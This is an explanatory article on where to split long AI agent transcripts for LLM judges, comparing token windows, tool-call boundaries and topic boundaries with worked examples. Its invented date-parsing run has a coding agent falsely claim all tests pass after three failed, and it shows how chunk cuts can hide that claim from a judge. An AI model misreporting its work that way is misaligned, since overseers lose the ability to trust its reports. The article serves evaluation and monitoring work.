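# Where to cut long agent transcripts for LLM judges: token windows, tool-call boundaries and topic boundaries

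## What an agent transcript contains and why judges read it in pieces

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads its instructions, calls a tool such as a command line or a web search, reads the result and decides on the next step, until the task is done or some limit stops it. The transcript is the ordered record of all this. Evaluators cannot read thousands of transcripts themselves, so they ask another language model, the judge, to grade each run or flag issues in it. If a transcript is long, the judge often receives it in contiguous pieces called chunks, one per call. Where the chunks begin and end determines which passages the judge can compare with each other.

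Evaluators read transcripts because a score doesn't show why an agent failed. The agent may have lacked the skill, hit a bug in the test environment, or refused the task. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, adds that a transcript can show whether a model misreports its progress or omits important information. A badly placed cut can hide misreporting by separating the false report from the evidence against it.

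### Tokens, messages and tool calls

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token of English text is roughly four characters or three-quarters of a word, so a transcript of 200,000 tokens is about 150,000 words long. Different models divide the same text differently. Every model has a context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text the model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. The guide lists windows of 1 million tokens for Anthropic's newer models and 200,000 for others. A judge's context window has to hold its instructions, the question, the transcript and its own answer.

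*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) sorts the contents of logs into what the model received (prompts, instructions, user messages), what it produced (responses, reasoning, tool calls), what the environment returned (tool outputs, terminal commands), and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. A message is one entry in the transcript. A turn runs from one user message up to the next, though some authors use the word for a single message. A turn in a chat may be only two messages long, but an entire agent run can be one turn because the user often writes once and then waits.

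Most of an agent's transcript consists of tool calls and tool results. The model cannot run a command itself. In the procedure described in OpenAI's *Function calling*, the developer's program sends the model a request and a list of tools. The model responds with a call that names a tool and its arguments, and the program runs the tool and sends the output back in a second request. The model then either answers or calls another tool. Because the model writes the call and the program supplies the result, the transcript holds them as separate entries. An identifier links the two; in OpenAI's format, the result repeats the call's `call_id`.

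Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a similar scheme, except that the result goes in a message with the role "user", although no human wrote it. The call is a block with an `id` in the model's message, and the result is a block with the matching `tool_use_id` in the next message. A script that cuts before every "user" message would therefore separate every call from its result. A model can also issue several calls at once, and a cut between their results leaves some of the calls without results.

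A call and its result form a call-result pair, and a pair is severed when no chunk contains both parts. The agent has some protection against this. In an April 2026 version of the same guide, Anthropic required results to follow immediately after their calls and described the error that a developer gets otherwise. A judge that receives the transcript as plain text inside a prompt has no comparable protection, because a chunk that opens with the output of an unknown command is still valid input.

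### Two reasons to cut

The simpler reason is that a transcript can be too long for a judge to process whole. *TRAIL* (2025) collects 148 agent traces from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and SWE-bench, which tests agents on software repair. Experts marked 841 errors in these traces. Three of the eight models used as judges could not process the full traces. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) ran newer judges on whole traces from the same collection, and each still had to leave out 6–9% of the GAIA traces and 22–29% of the SWE-bench ones. The paper, which proposes a judge that works on small spans, calls the problem "structural, not transitional."

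Judges can work well when they read a whole transcript at once. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a judge followed agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots. The final design put each run into a single request, which averaged about 145,000 input tokens. The largest model tested, at its highest reasoning setting, was right about whether a subgoal had been completed 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a human. This design worked only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors over the size of the request, the number of images or the context window, so a token count alone would not have predicted all of the failures.

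Transcript length is harder to determine than published token totals suggest. Dubois and colleagues allowed their agents up to 2.5 million tokens per run on a set of hacking challenges, and Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* puts the consumption of a modern coding agent and its sub-agents in the tens of millions. These figures count tokens consumed rather than tokens a judge would have to read. An agent sends its accumulated history back to the model with every call, and a usage count that includes input counts that history again each time. If the transcript grows steadily, an agent that makes 130 calls and finishes with a 200,000-token transcript has sent about 13 million tokens in total.

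When an agent's own window fills up, the surrounding software may compress the earlier conversation into a summary so that the agent can continue. By default, the tool that Meridian Labs documents merges the stretches before and after such a compression, so a judge can receive a longer conversation than the agent ever held at once. That conversation may not fit in the judge's window, even if the window is as large as the agent's.

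The other reason to cut a transcript, even one that fits in the judge's context window, is that judges read long input less reliably. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) found that their accuracy dropped sharply on trajectories above 32,000 tokens. Dubois and colleagues advise breaking up long transcripts for similar reasons, but they kept transcripts whole in their own worked example, a search for refusals, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

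### From transcript to verdict

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary judging as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is the supplied context, such as a rubric, and ŷ is the verdict. The judge has no evidence beyond x and C, and it cannot open a file or rerun a command to find missing information. The survey mostly covers newer judges that can.

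Chunking splits the transcript x into pieces x₁ to x_K. The judge gives a separate verdict ŷᵢ = J(xᵢ, C) on each piece, and a rule called a reducer combines the K verdicts into one. You et al. worry about evidence that never entered the record, such as the state of a database after the agent changed it. Cutting a complete record can create the same gap, because the evidence the judge needs may be in a different piece.

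Inspect Scout, an open-source library that UK AISI and Meridian Labs built together, has the whole procedure in working code. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* breaks it down roughly as follows:

1. Render the messages as text and number them M1, M2 and so on. The default drops system messages and keeps reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Numbering continues across chunks, so M43 is the same message wherever it lands.
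2. Cut the text if it exceeds the judge's window. Each segment takes up at most 80% of the available context.
3. Send each segment to the judge separately, with the same question, and collect an answer and an explanation that cites message numbers.
4. Combine the answers with a reducer. For a yes/no question the default is "yes" if any segment gave "yes".

The cutting step is a recent addition to the library: Meridian Labs (2026) introduced automatic segmentation on 16 March 2026.

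In the third step, the default prompt in Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* introduces the text as a transcript, places it between begin and end markers, and ends with the question. It does not mention that the text may be a fragment. A judge that receives the second of five chunks can infer that something came before only from the high message numbers and perhaps an abrupt opening.

### An invented run: the date-parsing bug

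In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a program's date parsing and forbids it to edit the tests. The system prompt is message 1, and the user's request, including the ban, is message 2. After that the agent works alone. The whole transcript is 200,000 tokens long and consists mostly of about 130 call-result pairs of about 1,500 tokens each.

About 30,000 tokens into the run, the agent calls the test suite in message 41. The result in message 42 shows that three tests fail. In message 43, the agent claims that all tests pass and continues.

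A judge with a 1-million-token window could read this whole transcript. For a judge with a 200,000-token window, Scout would split it into two segments, because the 80% rule limits each segment to 160,000 tokens. An evaluator who distrusts judges on long input might choose 30,000-token chunks instead. The first cut would then fall close to the test run, and a difference of a few hundred tokens in the early messages would determine whether it fell before or after message 42.

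Suppose the evaluator asks whether the agent misreported its progress, and the cut falls before message 42. The first chunk ends with a command to run the tests, so its judge can tell that the agent tested its work but not whether the tests passed. The second chunk opens with the result, which reports three failures, followed directly by the agent's claim that all tests pass. The second judge can see this contradiction but not the command, so it cannot tell whether the failures come from the full suite or a single file, or whether the agent tested the repaired code or an old copy. A cautious judge might therefore hesitate to call this a misreport, though the claim would still look suspicious.

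If the cut comes one message later, before message 43, the first chunk contains the command and the three failures. Failures are normal midway through a repair, so the judge has nothing to flag. The second chunk opens with the claim that all tests pass, and nothing nearby supports or contradicts it. The judge may mark the claim as unsupported or believe it, but cannot check it from the text unless the agent runs the tests again later in that chunk. A reducer that looks for a single "yes" does not help, because neither judge had grounds to give one.

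The second cut is tidier by most standards because it keeps the call-result pair whole and falls between two complete steps. But it is also the cut that hides the false claim. This conclusion rests only on which messages are in each chunk, and it would take experiments to show how real judges respond to such gaps.

### Three positions on where to cut

No study found so far compares the main answers directly on the judging of transcripts.

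- Fixed token windows: end every chunk after a set number of tokens, whatever the text at that point, so that the judge's load stays even and the splitter needs no knowledge of the transcript's format.
- Messages, turns and completed tool calls: cut only where one of these units is complete, because, as *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) argues, naive chunking breaks the link between an action and the observation that follows it.
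- Semantic boundaries: cut where the topic, the subtask or the phase of work changes, so that each chunk gives the judge one coherent stretch of work to assess.

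## The case for fixed token windows

A fixed-window splitter needs only the text of a transcript and a window size, w. It renders the whole log as one string, converts it to tokens and starts a new chunk after every w tokens, regardless of content. For a transcript of N tokens, chunk i runs from token (i − 1)w + 1 to token iw (or to token N, for the last chunk), and the number of chunks is K = ⌈N/w⌉, which is N/w rounded up.

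### The remainder

A transcript's length N is rarely an exact multiple of the window size w, so the last chunk is usually short. With w = 20,000, a transcript of 205,000 tokens gives ten full chunks and one of 5,000 tokens. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (Shashanka, Charan and Banu, 2025) describes the usual options: keep the short chunk, pad it to full length with filler tokens, or clip it. Padding helps models that need inputs of uniform length, but a judge doesn't need them. Clipping suits transcripts badly because it removes the end, where agents usually report on their work.

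Keeping the stub can distort a combined score. For numeric answers, the default reducer in Meridian Labs' Scout takes the mean of the segment scores. With these eleven chunks, the stub would get 9% of the weight but contain only 2.4% of the text.

A fourth option is to merge a short remainder into the chunk before it. *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* (Pittman, Medina-Santos and colleagues, 2026) used this rule when models labeled each word as informative or not in transcripts of people describing a picture, some of whom had aphasia, a language impairment. The researchers cut the transcripts into chunks of at most 16 tokens, which here means transcript words, and merged any remainder under 8 tokens into the preceding chunk. A transcript of 37 tokens would become chunks of 16 and 21. They merged short remainders because they expected calls with only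 one or two words to give unreliable labels. They chose 16 so that the model's reasoning (about 580 model tokens) and its list of labels (about 350) would fit comfortably within the output limit. Both reasons apply to agent logs, although the specific numbers don't. The researchers did not test other remainder rules.

The same rule at w = 20,000 would merge any remainder under 10,000 tokens into the previous chunk, so the last chunk could reach almost 30,000. An evaluator can avoid this by dividing the transcript evenly, which turns 205,000 tokens into eleven chunks of about 18,600.

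### What fixed windows offer

With fixed windows, the evaluator can calculate the number of calls and input tokens before any judge runs. If a transcript of N tokens is cut into K windows, and the question and rubric take p tokens, the total input is N + Kp. For example, a 200,000-token transcript cut into 20,000-token windows, with a 1,000-token prompt, needs ten calls of 21,000 tokens each, or 210,000 in total. The length of the judge's answers still varies, but the evaluator can cap it.

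Cutting text into fixed token windows takes almost no compute. *ChunkRank* (Nautiyal, Bhatt and Nautiyal, 2026) describes an open-source splitter that cut documents into as many as 11 chunks in under 15 milliseconds without calling a model. Splitting at topic boundaries usually requires running a model over the text first.

Fixed windows also work on any log that a program can turn into text. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* lists seven transcript sources it can read, including LangSmith, MLflow and Claude Code, and it also supports custom ones. A splitter that respects tool calls has to recognise them in every format, and a mistake about one format can separate every call from its result. For example, Anthropic's format puts tool results in "user" messages, so a splitter that cuts before each "user" message would separate them from their calls. A fixed window can split at most one pair per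 cut. This advantage is smaller for an evaluator who numbers the messages for the judge, because numbering already requires software that can tell messages apart.

The same text, tokenizer and window size w always give the same cuts, so an evaluator who rewrites the judge's prompt and reruns it knows that moved boundaries didn't change the verdicts. A language model asked to choose the boundaries may not choose the same ones each time, and Shashanka and colleagues warn that ambiguous instructions can make such boundaries inconsistent. But a rule that cuts between messages is just as repeatable as a fixed window. Fixed windows also give the same cuts only when the text is identical. If a developer adds 300 tokens to the system prompt, every later cut falls 300 tokens earlier in the conversation.

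If chunk length affects a judge's scores, chunks of equal length are easier to compare. *Traj-CoA* (2025) offers some indirect evidence that length matters. It predicts lung cancer risk from patient records by having a series of model calls each read one chunk and pass a summary to the next. On records of 80,000 tokens, predictions were best with 8,000-token chunks and worse with 2,000 or 16,000. The analysis used a single random seed, and shorter chunks also meant a longer chain of summaries (40 links at 2,000 tokens, 5 at 16,000), so chunk length may not explain the whole difference. If judges respond to length in a similar way, a mean score over chunks of 3,000 and 40,000 tokens reflects differences in chunk length as well as the agent's behaviour. Fixed windows remove that problem, though 20,000 tokens of test output still contain far fewer decisions than 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

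A document's own divisions can also be poor places to cut. In *LLMs for LLMs*, Klem and Al (2025) used a language model to answer questions about long contracts. They considered splitting at sections and paragraphs but chose uniform chunks, partly because legal documents refer back and forth between sections. Agent transcripts also refer back and forth between steps. In the date-parsing run, a cut between two complete steps separated the false claim from the test results that contradicted it. Some comparisons from retrieval, where software searches chunks for relevant passages, also favour plain token windows.

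### Counting tokens for the right judge

Tokenizers differ, so a 20,000-token window holds different amounts of text for different judges. The amount also depends on the kind of text, and *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) cautions against treating token counts as a stable unit of length. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, English text averages 3.1 characters per token on Claude 4.7 and 4.8, compared with about 4.2 to 4.8 on other tokenizers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said the same input could produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as on Opus 4.6. A 20,000-token chunk for the older model could therefore be 27,000 tokens for the newer one.

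Cutting again with the new tokenizer moves the boundaries. A transcript of 200,000 tokens could become 270,000, or 14 chunks instead of ten. To compare two judges on the same chunks, an evaluator should cut with one tokenizer and leave a margin in case the other produces more tokens. Simon Willison notes in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* that Anthropic's counting service accepts the name of any Claude model, so an evaluator can count the tokens in finished chunks for the judge that will read them.

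Some programs estimate the token count by dividing the number of characters by four instead of running a tokenizer. *MTA-Agent* (2026), which describes agents that search for answers using text and images, does this for GPT and Gemini models to decide when a conversation has passed a default limit of 128,000 tokens. If the text averaged 3.1 characters per token, an estimate of 128,000 would correspond to about 165,000 actual tokens.

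Nautiyal and colleagues measured the drawbacks of this shortcut on 500 long English documents, with a limit of 6,000 tokens per chunk for GPT-4o mini. LangChain, which appears in the table below, is a widely used programming library with its own text splitters.

| How the splitter measured length | Chunks over the limit | Average share of limit used | Largest chunk (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, four characters per token | 0.64% | 75.0% | 7,375 |
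| LangChain, lower character limit | 0% | 39.3% | 4,559 |
| LangChain, tokenizer supplied by the user | 0% | 84.5% | 5,979 |
| ChunkRank, tokenizer chosen from the model's name | 0% | 75.9% | 6,000 |

Lowering the character limit prevented overflow but produced 1.9 times as many chunks. The shortcut is much worse outside English. On a short sample text, it under-counted Chinese and Japanese tokens by 71%. Counting with the judge's tokenizer avoids both problems, and any of these libraries can do it if the user supplies that tokenizer.

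ChunkRank's contribution is to look up the tokenizer and the token limit from the model's name. Its registry covers 90 models and stores each one's context window W and a reserve R for the prompt and the answer. The largest permitted chunk is B = W − R tokens. To make a chunk, the program takes about 4 × B characters and counts the tokens. If there are too many, it uses binary search on the end point to find the longest stretch that fits.

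ChunkRank's guarantee against overflow is exact for only 49 of the 90 models. For the other 41, it estimates the token count with an OpenAI tokenizer. On one English document, the estimate was 0.3% to 11.3% too low for the models the researchers could check. At a limit of 128,000 tokens, an 11.3% error is about 14,000 tokens, far more than the default reserve of 512 to 1,024. They could not check Claude because its tokenizer is not public. If the OpenAI tokenizer falls within the range that *M-GATE* gives for other tokenizers, it would miss at least a quarter of the tokens for a Claude 4.7 judge. Registries also go out of date, and an audit of this one found two models listed with 200,000-token windows that now accept 1 million tokens.

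A judge needs a larger reserve than a program that returns short answers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that a model's hidden reasoning takes up space in its context window. The small models in the aphasia study needed about 930 tokens to reason about and label 16 words, which would overrun a 512-token reserve. Scout's 80% rule reserves 40,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window. These limits matter most when w is close to the judge's maximum. With 20,000-token chunks and a 200,000-token judge, a counting error won't cause an overflow, but it will still move the cuts.

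### Cuts inside words, commands and messages

Even with an exact token count, a chunk can end in the middle of a word, a JSON object or a line of code. The judge can often detect that something is missing, but this is harder when the fragment looks complete. Suppose the coding agent runs `pytest tests/test_dates.py`, which tests one file, and the chunk ends after `pytest tests/`. The judge gets a valid command that runs the whole test suite.

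A cut inside a message can also separate some of the text from its label. If the label M42 is in one chunk and half of the test output is in the next, the second judge has no label to cite for a finding in that half. Moving each cut back to the nearest line break and repeating the message label at the start of the new chunk would fix most of this, but the chunks would be slightly uneven and the splitter would have to recognize message labels.

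### Nine cuts in the date-parsing run

With w = 20,000, the invented coding-agent transcript of 200,000 tokens divides into ten chunks, with nine cuts, one every 20,000 tokens. Its 130 or so call-result pairs take up about 195,000 tokens, or 97.5% of the text, so if the cuts fall without regard to content, on average 8.8 of the nine will land inside a pair. The number of pairs is realistic, if on the high side. *TurnCost* (2026) sampled 600 coding-agent runs in four sets, and the median run in each set had between 60 and 134 turns, where a turn is one request to the model. A run with fewer turns would have just as many cuts unless it also had fewer tokens.

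A cut inside a pair may separate the call from its result. It may also fall partway through a long result, so that one judge sees the command and the first part of the output while the next sees only the rest. Either way, the cuts split at most nine of the 130 pairs.

The test run in messages 41 to 43 falls in the middle of the second chunk, so one judge sees the command, the failures and the false claim together. The 20,000-token window did better here than the earlier 30,000-token one only by luck, and an evaluator can't know in advance which window size will keep the important evidence in one chunk.

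### Broken structure and the reply from overlap

Critics object that fixed windows ignore a transcript's structure. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* calls the resulting breaks between actions and observations inevitable. That is too strong for a run in which 121 of 130 pairs stay whole, but a single broken pair can contain the evidence for the verdict. Shashanka and colleagues expect fixed chunks to do worse on dialogue, where meaning often depends on what came before. Klem and Al, who chose uniform chunks, concede that cutting through key context can drastically reduce performance.

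Nautiyal and colleagues found that, when questions required evidence from several passages, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the exact answer to 55.1% of them after reading the whole document, but only 34.6% after reading 256-token chunks separately. They found no significant difference on questions that needed a single passage. They had deliberately split short documents into very small pieces, and they did not try other boundaries. The result therefore shows that separating evidence reduces accuracy, and cuts at message or topic boundaries can also separate evidence.

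Defenders of fixed windows reply that overlap repairs the damage, so the cuts can stay simple. Klem and Al add a chunk for every two neighbouring chunks, made from the second half of one and the first half of the next, so that text on either side of a cut appears together in the middle of the added chunk. For the date-parsing run, this would add nine calls to the original ten. Another version uses fewer tokens by repeating only the end of each chunk at the start of the next. Shashanka and colleagues suggest an overlap of 10–25% of the window. Even 10% of a 20,000-token window is longer than a typical pair in this run, though a long test log could still exceed it.

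## The case for cutting at messages, turns and completed tool calls

Overlap repairs a bad cut by repeating text. A splitter that can tell messages apart can avoid many bad cuts by ending each chunk after a complete message, turn or call-result pair. These three rules are easy to confuse, but they produce very different chunks.

### Messages, turns and pairs

A splitter that cuts between messages adds whole messages to a chunk until the next one doesn't fit. No command is cut in half, and all the text keeps its message label, so the judge can cite it. But a tool call and its result are separate messages, so a cut can fall between them.

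This rule tends to put cuts between a call and its result. If a typical pair in the date-parsing run has a 100-token call and a 1,400-token result, results make up 14 of every 15 tokens, so the first message that doesn't fit is a result about 93% of the time. The splitter closes the chunk just before that result, separating it from its call. A fixed window that ended halfway through the same result would at least show the first judge part of the output. The splitter can avoid most of these splits by keeping the message that crosses the limit and closing the chunk after it. About 93% of cuts then follow a completed result, and chunks usually exceed the limit by less than 1,400 tokens.

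Cutting between turns keeps each user message together with everything the model did in response. This works well for dialogue, such as a support chat with 60 short turns, where the splitter can group whole turns until a chunk is full. In the date-parsing run, however, the user writes only once, so all 200,000 tokens belong to one turn and the rule never makes a cut. A function in Strands Agents, a library for building agents, has the same limitation. It shortens an agent's history by searching for a user message to start from, and it rejects tool results that have lost their calls. If it finds no suitable message, it returns the end of the list, as it would for any starting point after message 2 of this run.

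The third rule allows a cut only where every call so far has a result. The splitter adds each new call's identifier to a list of open calls and removes it when the result arrives. The transcript can be split safely wherever the list is empty. Most turn boundaries qualify, because a model normally finishes its calls before it answers the user. The date-parsing run has about 130 more of these points, one after each result.

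The splitter has to match tool calls to their results, but not every log has identifiers for this. According to *agx-tui 0.2.1*, which documents software for reading agent logs, Gemini puts a call and its result in a single object, and logs in the general OpenAI-compatible format rely on position. Matching by position could pair a result with the wrong call if results arrive out of order.

This third rule doesn't need a model to find boundaries, because the log already contains them. Moving a cut to the next safe point in the date-parsing run shifts it by less than 1,500 tokens, or 7.5% of a 20,000-token chunk. The judge then always sees an action with its outcome. Experiments are needed to find out whether separating the two changes judges' verdicts.

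### How STITCH chooses a cut

Huawei's CodeArts Model Team turned the third rule into a formula in April 2026, in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*. The team's method, STITCH, selects good stretches of coding-agent transcripts as training data for other models:

1. A simple statistical classifier discards weak transcripts, using features such as the share of successful tool calls and the number of tokens consumed.
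2. A splitter cuts the remaining transcripts into chunks.
3. A judge reads each chunk along with a short summary of what came before. It divides the chunk into subtasks and scores each one from 1 to 10.
4. A final step combines the scored subtasks into an assessment of the whole run.
5. Subtasks that reach a set score become training data, even if the run as a whole did poorly. The team also trains on entire transcripts.

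For the second step, the team treats a transcript as a sequence of N steps, s₁ to s_N, where a step is roughly one message. A safety function σ gives each step a value of 1 or 0. It is 1 if the splitter may cut after that step, for example because a result has just arrived, and 0 if a tool is still running. The splitter also has a minimum chunk length, L_min, and a maximum, L_max. If the previous chunk ended at step tₖ₋₁, the next one ends at

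tₖ = min(Sₖ ∪ {tₖ₋₁ + L_max}),

where Sₖ contains every later step t with σ(s_t) = 1 and t − tₖ₋₁ ≥ L_min. In words, the chunk ends at the first safe point after it reaches the minimum length. If it reaches the maximum before finding one, it ends there anyway.

The paper gives no values for the two limits, so this example uses a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 8 on an invented transcript of 19 steps. Step 1 is the user's request. Steps 2 to 7 are three calls, each followed by its result. In step 8 the agent issues six calls at once, and their results arrive separately in steps 9 to 14. Steps 15 to 18 are two more calls with their results, and step 19 is the agent's final report.

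| Chunk | Steps | Why it ends there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–5 | Step 5 is the first safe point after the minimum |
| 2 | 6–13 | Some of the six calls are still open, and the maximum forces a cut |
| 3 | 14–18 | Step 18 is the first safe point after the minimum |
| 4 | 19 | The transcript ends |

The second cut separates the sixth parallel call, in step 8, from its result in step 14, one step after the chunk ends. So the formula keeps pairs together only if there is a safe point before the maximum. The last chunk is also awkward, because its judge sees the agent's final report without any of the work it describes. In STITCH, the summary of earlier chunks may make up for some of this.

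Because the formula cuts at the earliest safe point, the minimum determines the length of most chunks. In a run where calls and results alternate, chunks would be four steps long and the maximum of eight would never apply. The date-parsing run would break into about 65 chunks of roughly 3,000 tokens each. An evaluator who wanted chunks of about 20,000 tokens would have to set the minimum at 26 steps.

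Cutting at the latest safe point before the maximum would give fewer, fuller chunks. The 19-step transcript would split into steps 1–7, 8–14 and 15–19. All six parallel calls would be in the same chunk as their results, and the final report would follow two completed calls. This result is partly due to how the example is built, and the team did not compare the two versions.

The formula also counts steps rather than tokens. The team introduced the limits to keep chunks within the judge's context window, but a limit on steps can't guarantee that, because eight steps might come to 500 tokens, or to 100,000 if one prints a long log. A splitter for judges would have to count tokens as well.

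The paper lists the arrival of a new user instruction as a safe point, and its formula puts the cut after the safe step. Taken literally, this would make the instruction the last message of one chunk and put the work done in response in the next. A splitter should cut before a user's message.

### What STITCH's scores measure

The team trained several models on the selected data and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. For comparison, it also trained them with ordinary rejection sampling, which usually means keeping only the successful attempts. The figures are the percentage of repairs each model completed, averaged over three runs.

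| Model | Before training | Ordinary filtering | STITCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.6 | 34.4 | 43.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion parameters) | 42.2 | 43.0 | 48.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 (230 billion) | 73.8 | 72.8 | 75.8 |
| GLM-4.7 (355 billion) | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.4 |

STITCH beat ordinary filtering for every model, by 9 percentage points for the smallest and by 3 to 5.4 points for the others. On Java repairs, MiniMax M2.5 running in the team's own agent software rose from 37.5% to 38.3% with ordinary filtering and to 43.8% with STITCH.

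These results can't be credited to the boundary rule, because the two training methods differ in much more than where the chunks end. STITCH also adds the statistical classifier, the judge's scores for subtasks and the summaries passed between chunks, and it trains only on the tokens it rates as valuable. The team did not test the same pipeline with only the boundary rule changed to fixed-length chunks. They attribute the smallest model's large gain to its improvement at writing commands that run and at finishing and submitting its work, which better training data could produce wherever the cuts fell.

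The tests also measured the trained models rather than the judge. A judge could misjudge many chunks and still select better-than-average training data. The paper states that fixed-length chunks lead to "hallucinated or penalized evaluations", but it doesn't report how often, or compare the judge's scores with human ones. STITCH is therefore good evidence that the boundary rule can work inside a large pipeline, but it gives little evidence of how much the rule contributes.

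### Whole messages in Inspect Scout

Inspect Scout is a closer match than STITCH because it splits transcripts for judging. It fills each segment with complete messages, up to 80% of the context window. According to Meridian Labs, an evaluator can override the window size that Scout detects. Setting it to 25,000 tokens would produce segments of up to about 20,000 tokens, even if the judge's actual window is much larger.

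The guides and the release notes from Meridian Labs (2026), up to the entry for 6 May 2026, don't specify whether Scout keeps call-result pairs together or what happens to a single message that exceeds the limit. The release notes do list a helper function, added in January, that finds the message behind a given tool-call identifier. Scout therefore has the information it would need to keep pairs together, but the documentation doesn't specify whether its splitter uses it.

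Scout gives programs access to the list of messages in each segment, so an evaluator can write a short script to look for segments that contain a tool result without its call. If the script finds any, the evaluator can choose the cuts instead of Scout. Scout's segmenting function accepts any list of messages, and Meridian Labs' *Custom Scanners* describes loaders that supply such lists to a judge. A loader could cut the transcript at safe split points and pass on each piece. The pieces would have to stay below Scout's limit, or Scout would cut them again.

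Scout can also leave out all tool calls and results. No call can then be separated from its result, and the date-parsing run shrinks from 200,000 tokens to about 5,000. But the judge would see the claim that all tests pass without the test results, so this option is unsuitable for most questions about honesty.

### Sub-agents and compacted context

Coding agents such as Claude Code often hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which may run in parallel. A chronological log can then mix messages from several agents, so neighbouring messages may be unrelated. Scout can rebuild the log as a tree of spans, each containing the work of one agent. The judge reads each span separately and gives a verdict on it. In Meridian Labs' example of a Claude Code session, this produces five spans. A depth setting can limit the judge to the main agent, or to the main agent and its direct sub-agents.

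Spans keep each agent's calls with its own results, but they separate a sub-agent's report from the evidence for it. Suppose the main agent in the date-parsing run asked a sub-agent to run the tests, and the sub-agent wrongly reported that they all passed. In the main span, the judge would see the request and the reply as a completed pair, while the test output would be in the sub-agent's span. A judge reading the sub-agent's span could catch the false report, but an evaluator who scanned only the main agent's span would miss it.

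Scout also skips what it calls utility spans, which are single-turn helpers with different system prompts, such as a program that checks commands before they run. Skipping them reduces the number of calls to the judge, but it would be the wrong choice for an evaluator who wants to know why a dangerous command got through.

Compaction, which shortens an agent's earlier conversation, often to a summary, creates another kind of boundary. In Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation framework, automatic compaction starts by default when the conversation fills 90% of the agent's context window, or 180,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window. Scout joins the parts before and after compaction by default, but an evaluator can instead give the judge only the last part or the last few, or have Scout return every part as a separate list.

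The right option depends on the question the judge has to answer. Suppose the summary leaves out the user's ban on editing tests, and the agent edits one afterwards. A judge that reads the joined transcript can see that the agent broke the rule. A judge that reads only the last part can't, but it sees what the agent saw, so it can better assess whether the agent acted reasonably. An evaluator needs both readings to tell whether the agent forgot the instruction or ignored it.

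Keeping only the last part can also remove the evidence. If compaction happened 180,000 tokens into the date-parsing run, the judge would get a summary and the final 20,000 tokens. It would miss the false claim in message 43 unless the summary mentioned it.

### Parallel, late and missing results

When an agent makes several tool calls at once, the splitter should keep the message containing the calls together with all their results. If they don't fit in one chunk, the splitter can cut between two results and repeat the calling message at the start of the next chunk, marked as a repeat. In the 19-step example, chunk 3 would then start with a copy of step 8, followed by the sixth result.

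Late results are harder to handle. An agent may start a long job, do other work and receive the output 50 messages later. Until then, at least one call is open, so there is no safe place to cut. STITCH would cut at its maximum length. Strands Agents has a function that moves a proposed cut forward until it no longer separates a call from its result, and raises an error if it reaches the end of the messages first. An error is reasonable for software that edits an agent's own history, because the model's provider may reject a result without its call. For a judge, an imperfect cut is better than leaving the transcript unread.

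The function also checks only the message at the proposed cut. As documented, it could accept a cut just before a new call that gets an immediate result, even while an older call is still open. The splitter can avoid this by keeping a list of open calls. If a chunk has to end while calls are open, the splitter can cut where the fewest are open and copy each of those calls into the chunk that contains its result.

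Some tools respond at once with a job number, and the agent asks for the output later. Each call has a result, so any point between the calls looks safe to cut, but a cut there can separate the command that started the job from its output. The splitter would have to match the job numbers to detect the connection.

Some calls never get a result, perhaps because the tool crashed or the run hit its time limit. If the splitter waited for the result, it would find no safe place to cut in the rest of the transcript. Because the log is already finished, the splitter can search ahead and close the call immediately if there is no result. It should add a note for the judge that the result is missing from the log, because the judge might otherwise treat it as being in another chunk.

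### Token limits in aicx-parser

A practical splitter has to combine safe cutting points with token limits. For example, aicx-parser prepares coding-agent sessions for search. Its splitting code, VetCoders' *chunker.rs* (2026), sets a target of 1,500 tokens per chunk, a minimum of 500, a maximum of 2,500 and an overlap of two messages. It adds whole messages until the chunk reaches the target, but stops earlier if the next message would take the chunk past the maximum.

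The program doesn't check for open calls, so it can separate a call from its result. For example, if a chunk starts with a 200-token call and the result is 2,400 tokens, the program counts 2,640 tokens, including 20 for each message's header. That exceeds the maximum, so the call becomes a chunk by itself and the result goes into the next one. The overlap doesn't carry the call into the next chunk, because the program skips the overlap when it would repeat a whole chunk. The first chunk is also well below the 500-token minimum, which the cutting code never applies.

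Chunks also end when the date changes, so a command that runs past midnight is separated from its output. If the log labels its entries by type, the program also cuts wherever the type changes. VetCoders' *timeline.rs* (2026) puts tool calls and tool results in one category and the agent's replies in another. In the date-parsing run, the failed tests in message 42 and the false claim in message 43 would then always be in different chunks. That may be fine for a search index, but a judge needs to compare these two messages.

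The settings themselves are still useful for judging, with larger numbers and a check for open calls. With a target of 20,000 tokens, a minimum of 5,000 and a maximum of 30,000, the rule could be:

1. Match every call to its result and mark the safe split points.
2. Add whole messages until the chunk reaches 20,000 tokens, then end it at the next safe point.
3. If the chunk would pass 30,000 tokens first, go back to the last safe point, as long as that leaves at least 5,000 tokens.
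4. If there is no such point, cut between messages before the maximum and repeat any open calls at the start of the next chunk.

In the date-parsing run, a typical chunk would hold 14 pairs, or 21,000 tokens. The transcript would divide into about ten chunks, as with fixed windows of 20,000 tokens, but all 130 pairs would stay whole.

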